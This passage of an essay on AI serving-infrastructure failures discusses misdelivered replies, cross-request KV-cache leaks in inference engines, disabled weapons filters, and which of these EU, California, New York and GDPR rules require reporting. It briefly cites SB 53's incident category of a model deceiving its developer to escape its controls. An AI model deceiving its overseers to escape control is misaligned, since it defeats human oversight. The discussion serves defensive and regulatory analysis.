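Ownership checks compare the label on a piece of data with the identity of the person about to receive it. Because they cover every request, they are much better than sampling at catching rare faults. In the Copilot case, a check at the delivering server could have caught the first misdelivered reply, while a tester would have needed hundreds of thousands of requests to be confident of seeing one.

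The same idea applies to the KV cache inside the serving engine. Engines such as vLLM reserve one large region of GPU memory and divide it among requests. If a bug makes one request read another's block, nothing crashes, because the program is allowed to use all of that memory. *KVGuard* (2026) reproduces a series of real bugs in vLLM and SGLang, some of which let one request read or write another's cached state, and presents a checker that detected all of them. Popular engines have therefore had bugs that could leak one user's text to another, though this does not show that any of the unconfirmed reports of strangers' text in Claude's and Cursor's replies was a leak.

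An ownership check cannot detect a timing leak, because each customer still receives the right reply, so the safety case needs to state which users share a cache. The check also fails if the ownership label is wrong, for example when a reseller sends thousands of people's requests under one account.

Other companies hold some of this evidence. A business that builds on Claude through Google Cloud cannot inspect Google's proxies or Anthropic's samplers, so its safety case has to rely on what those companies tell it. If a supplier disclosed a rate and a start date after each incident, as GitHub did by email and Google did not, its customers could include them in their safety cases.

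### Is this a safety problem?

Many engineers would object that these are ordinary security and reliability faults, and that both fields already have standards, severity scores and people on call. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu et al., 2025) sorts such bugs into six kinds of symptom and 28 root causes, much as a study of database bugs might. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) takes a similar approach to production incidents at a large cloud platform. The engineers could also argue that "AI safety" loses its meaning if it includes every outage, and that teams worried about biological weapons have more important work than fixing bugs that put stray Thai characters in a model's output. Anthropic's own policy reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, and almost none of the serving-stack cases come close to that level.

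A lot of this is right. The people who fixed redis-py did not need a theory of AI alignment, and the best remedies for misrouting come from web engineering. A company that made its safety team responsible for these faults would probably fix them more slowly.

Reliability and security standards do miss some things, though. Reliability teams measure whether a service responds. A machine that answers fluently but wrongly will usually pass the health probes from a load balancer of the kind in the study of production incidents. GitHub's public availability report for September 2025 omitted the misdelivered replies. Security scores cover confidentiality, integrity and availability, but not whether a model has become more willing to help with something dangerous. Neither reliability nor security teams normally check whether a fault has invalidated a test run months earlier.

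Some reliability engineers do not accept the division between reliability and safety. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) treats confident wrong outputs as a reliability problem, but under ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800, which are safety standards for road vehicles. When a car's software misjudges a distance, the reliability failure is also a safety failure. The paper's remedy is to monitor the whole system while it runs, because nobody can prove the AI component correct in advance.

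*AI Safety* (2026) counts weaknesses in infrastructure, permissions and oversight as system-level safety failures, separate from failures in what a model tries to do. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes many criticisms of "model-centric" governance as compelling. Critics argue that constraining models does little to prevent harm and may obstruct useful applications. If they are right, regulators should scrutinize deployment more closely, though opponents of any new duties on model developers could use the same argument.

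The dispute matters less if the test is whether a fault could make a safety claim false. The missing filters plainly did that to Anthropic's claim about weapons, so they belong in the safety case even though the cause was a mundane flag. The ChatGPT leak of 2023 did not affect any claim about dangerous help, and a privacy team can handle it. It is unclear whether the faults that degraded answers in 2025 made a safety claim false, because Anthropic has published no refusal scores from the affected servers. That uncertainty is a good reason to tell safety staff about such faults, though they need not run the repairs.

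Labeling a serving failure a safety incident affects disclosure. Reliability teams publish postmortems by choice, but the law now requires some disclosure of safety incidents. The commentator Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, appreciated the detail in Anthropic's postmortem but thought that even this felt like the minimum level of transparency and that users were owed more.

### Which failures companies must report

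The table applies current law to the earlier cases, some of which happened before these laws took effect.

| Failure | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers receive account data or replies | Possibly | No | Yes, if it includes personal data, unless the risk to people is unlikely |
| A fault degrades the model's answers | Only if serious harm follows | Only if the harm is catastrophic | Normally no |
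| Weapons filters do not run | Not as a serious incident, unless harm follows | Only if the harm is catastrophic | No |
| Someone confirms another user's text through a cache | Possibly | No | As for strangers receiving data |

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The general-purpose AI code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines for a first report, from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for breaches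 of fundamental-rights obligations.

Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a provider whose proxies sent personal data to strangers might have to report a serious AI incident as well as a data breach. But on that reading almost any privacy failure in a chatbot would qualify, and the definition of a serious incident sets no minimum severity for a breach.

The filter gap caused no known harm, so it falls outside the definition. Another provision of the code fits it better. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each covered model explaining why they consider its risks acceptable, and they must update the report if they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. Eleven months without a filter that the explanation relied on would seem to qualify. The public might not learn of the gap, since the code does not require signatories to publish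 these reports in full.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident: loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A filter that fails to run is not a critical safety incident unless someone exploits the failure and severe harm results.

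SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic published its "very low" rating in February 2026, after the law took effect, and later raised it to "low". The exception probably protects Anthropic because it believed the filters were running. A developer that published the same rating after receiving a warning would be in a weaker position. Anthropic wrote in the February report that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and handles the statutory definitions in separate compliance documents.

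New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered a critical failure of technical or administrative controls if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That describes the filter gap much more closely than anything in California's law. Later amendments aligned the act's definition with California's and removed this near-miss provision.

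The GDPR covers misdelivery better because it does not require proof of harm. Its definition of a personal data breach includes accidental disclosure, so the 72-hour rule at issue in OpenAI's Italian case applies. The company responsible for the data must also keep a record of every breach, including those it does not report. A supplier that processes data for another company must inform that company of a breach without undue delay, whatever the level of risk.

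If Google processes a misrouted reply for GitHub, and GitHub processes it for a European business, these duties require Google to tell GitHub and GitHub to tell the business, which then decides whether to notify a regulator. Because GitHub kept no replies, a business with no log of its own would have had to judge the risk to people without knowing what the reply contained.
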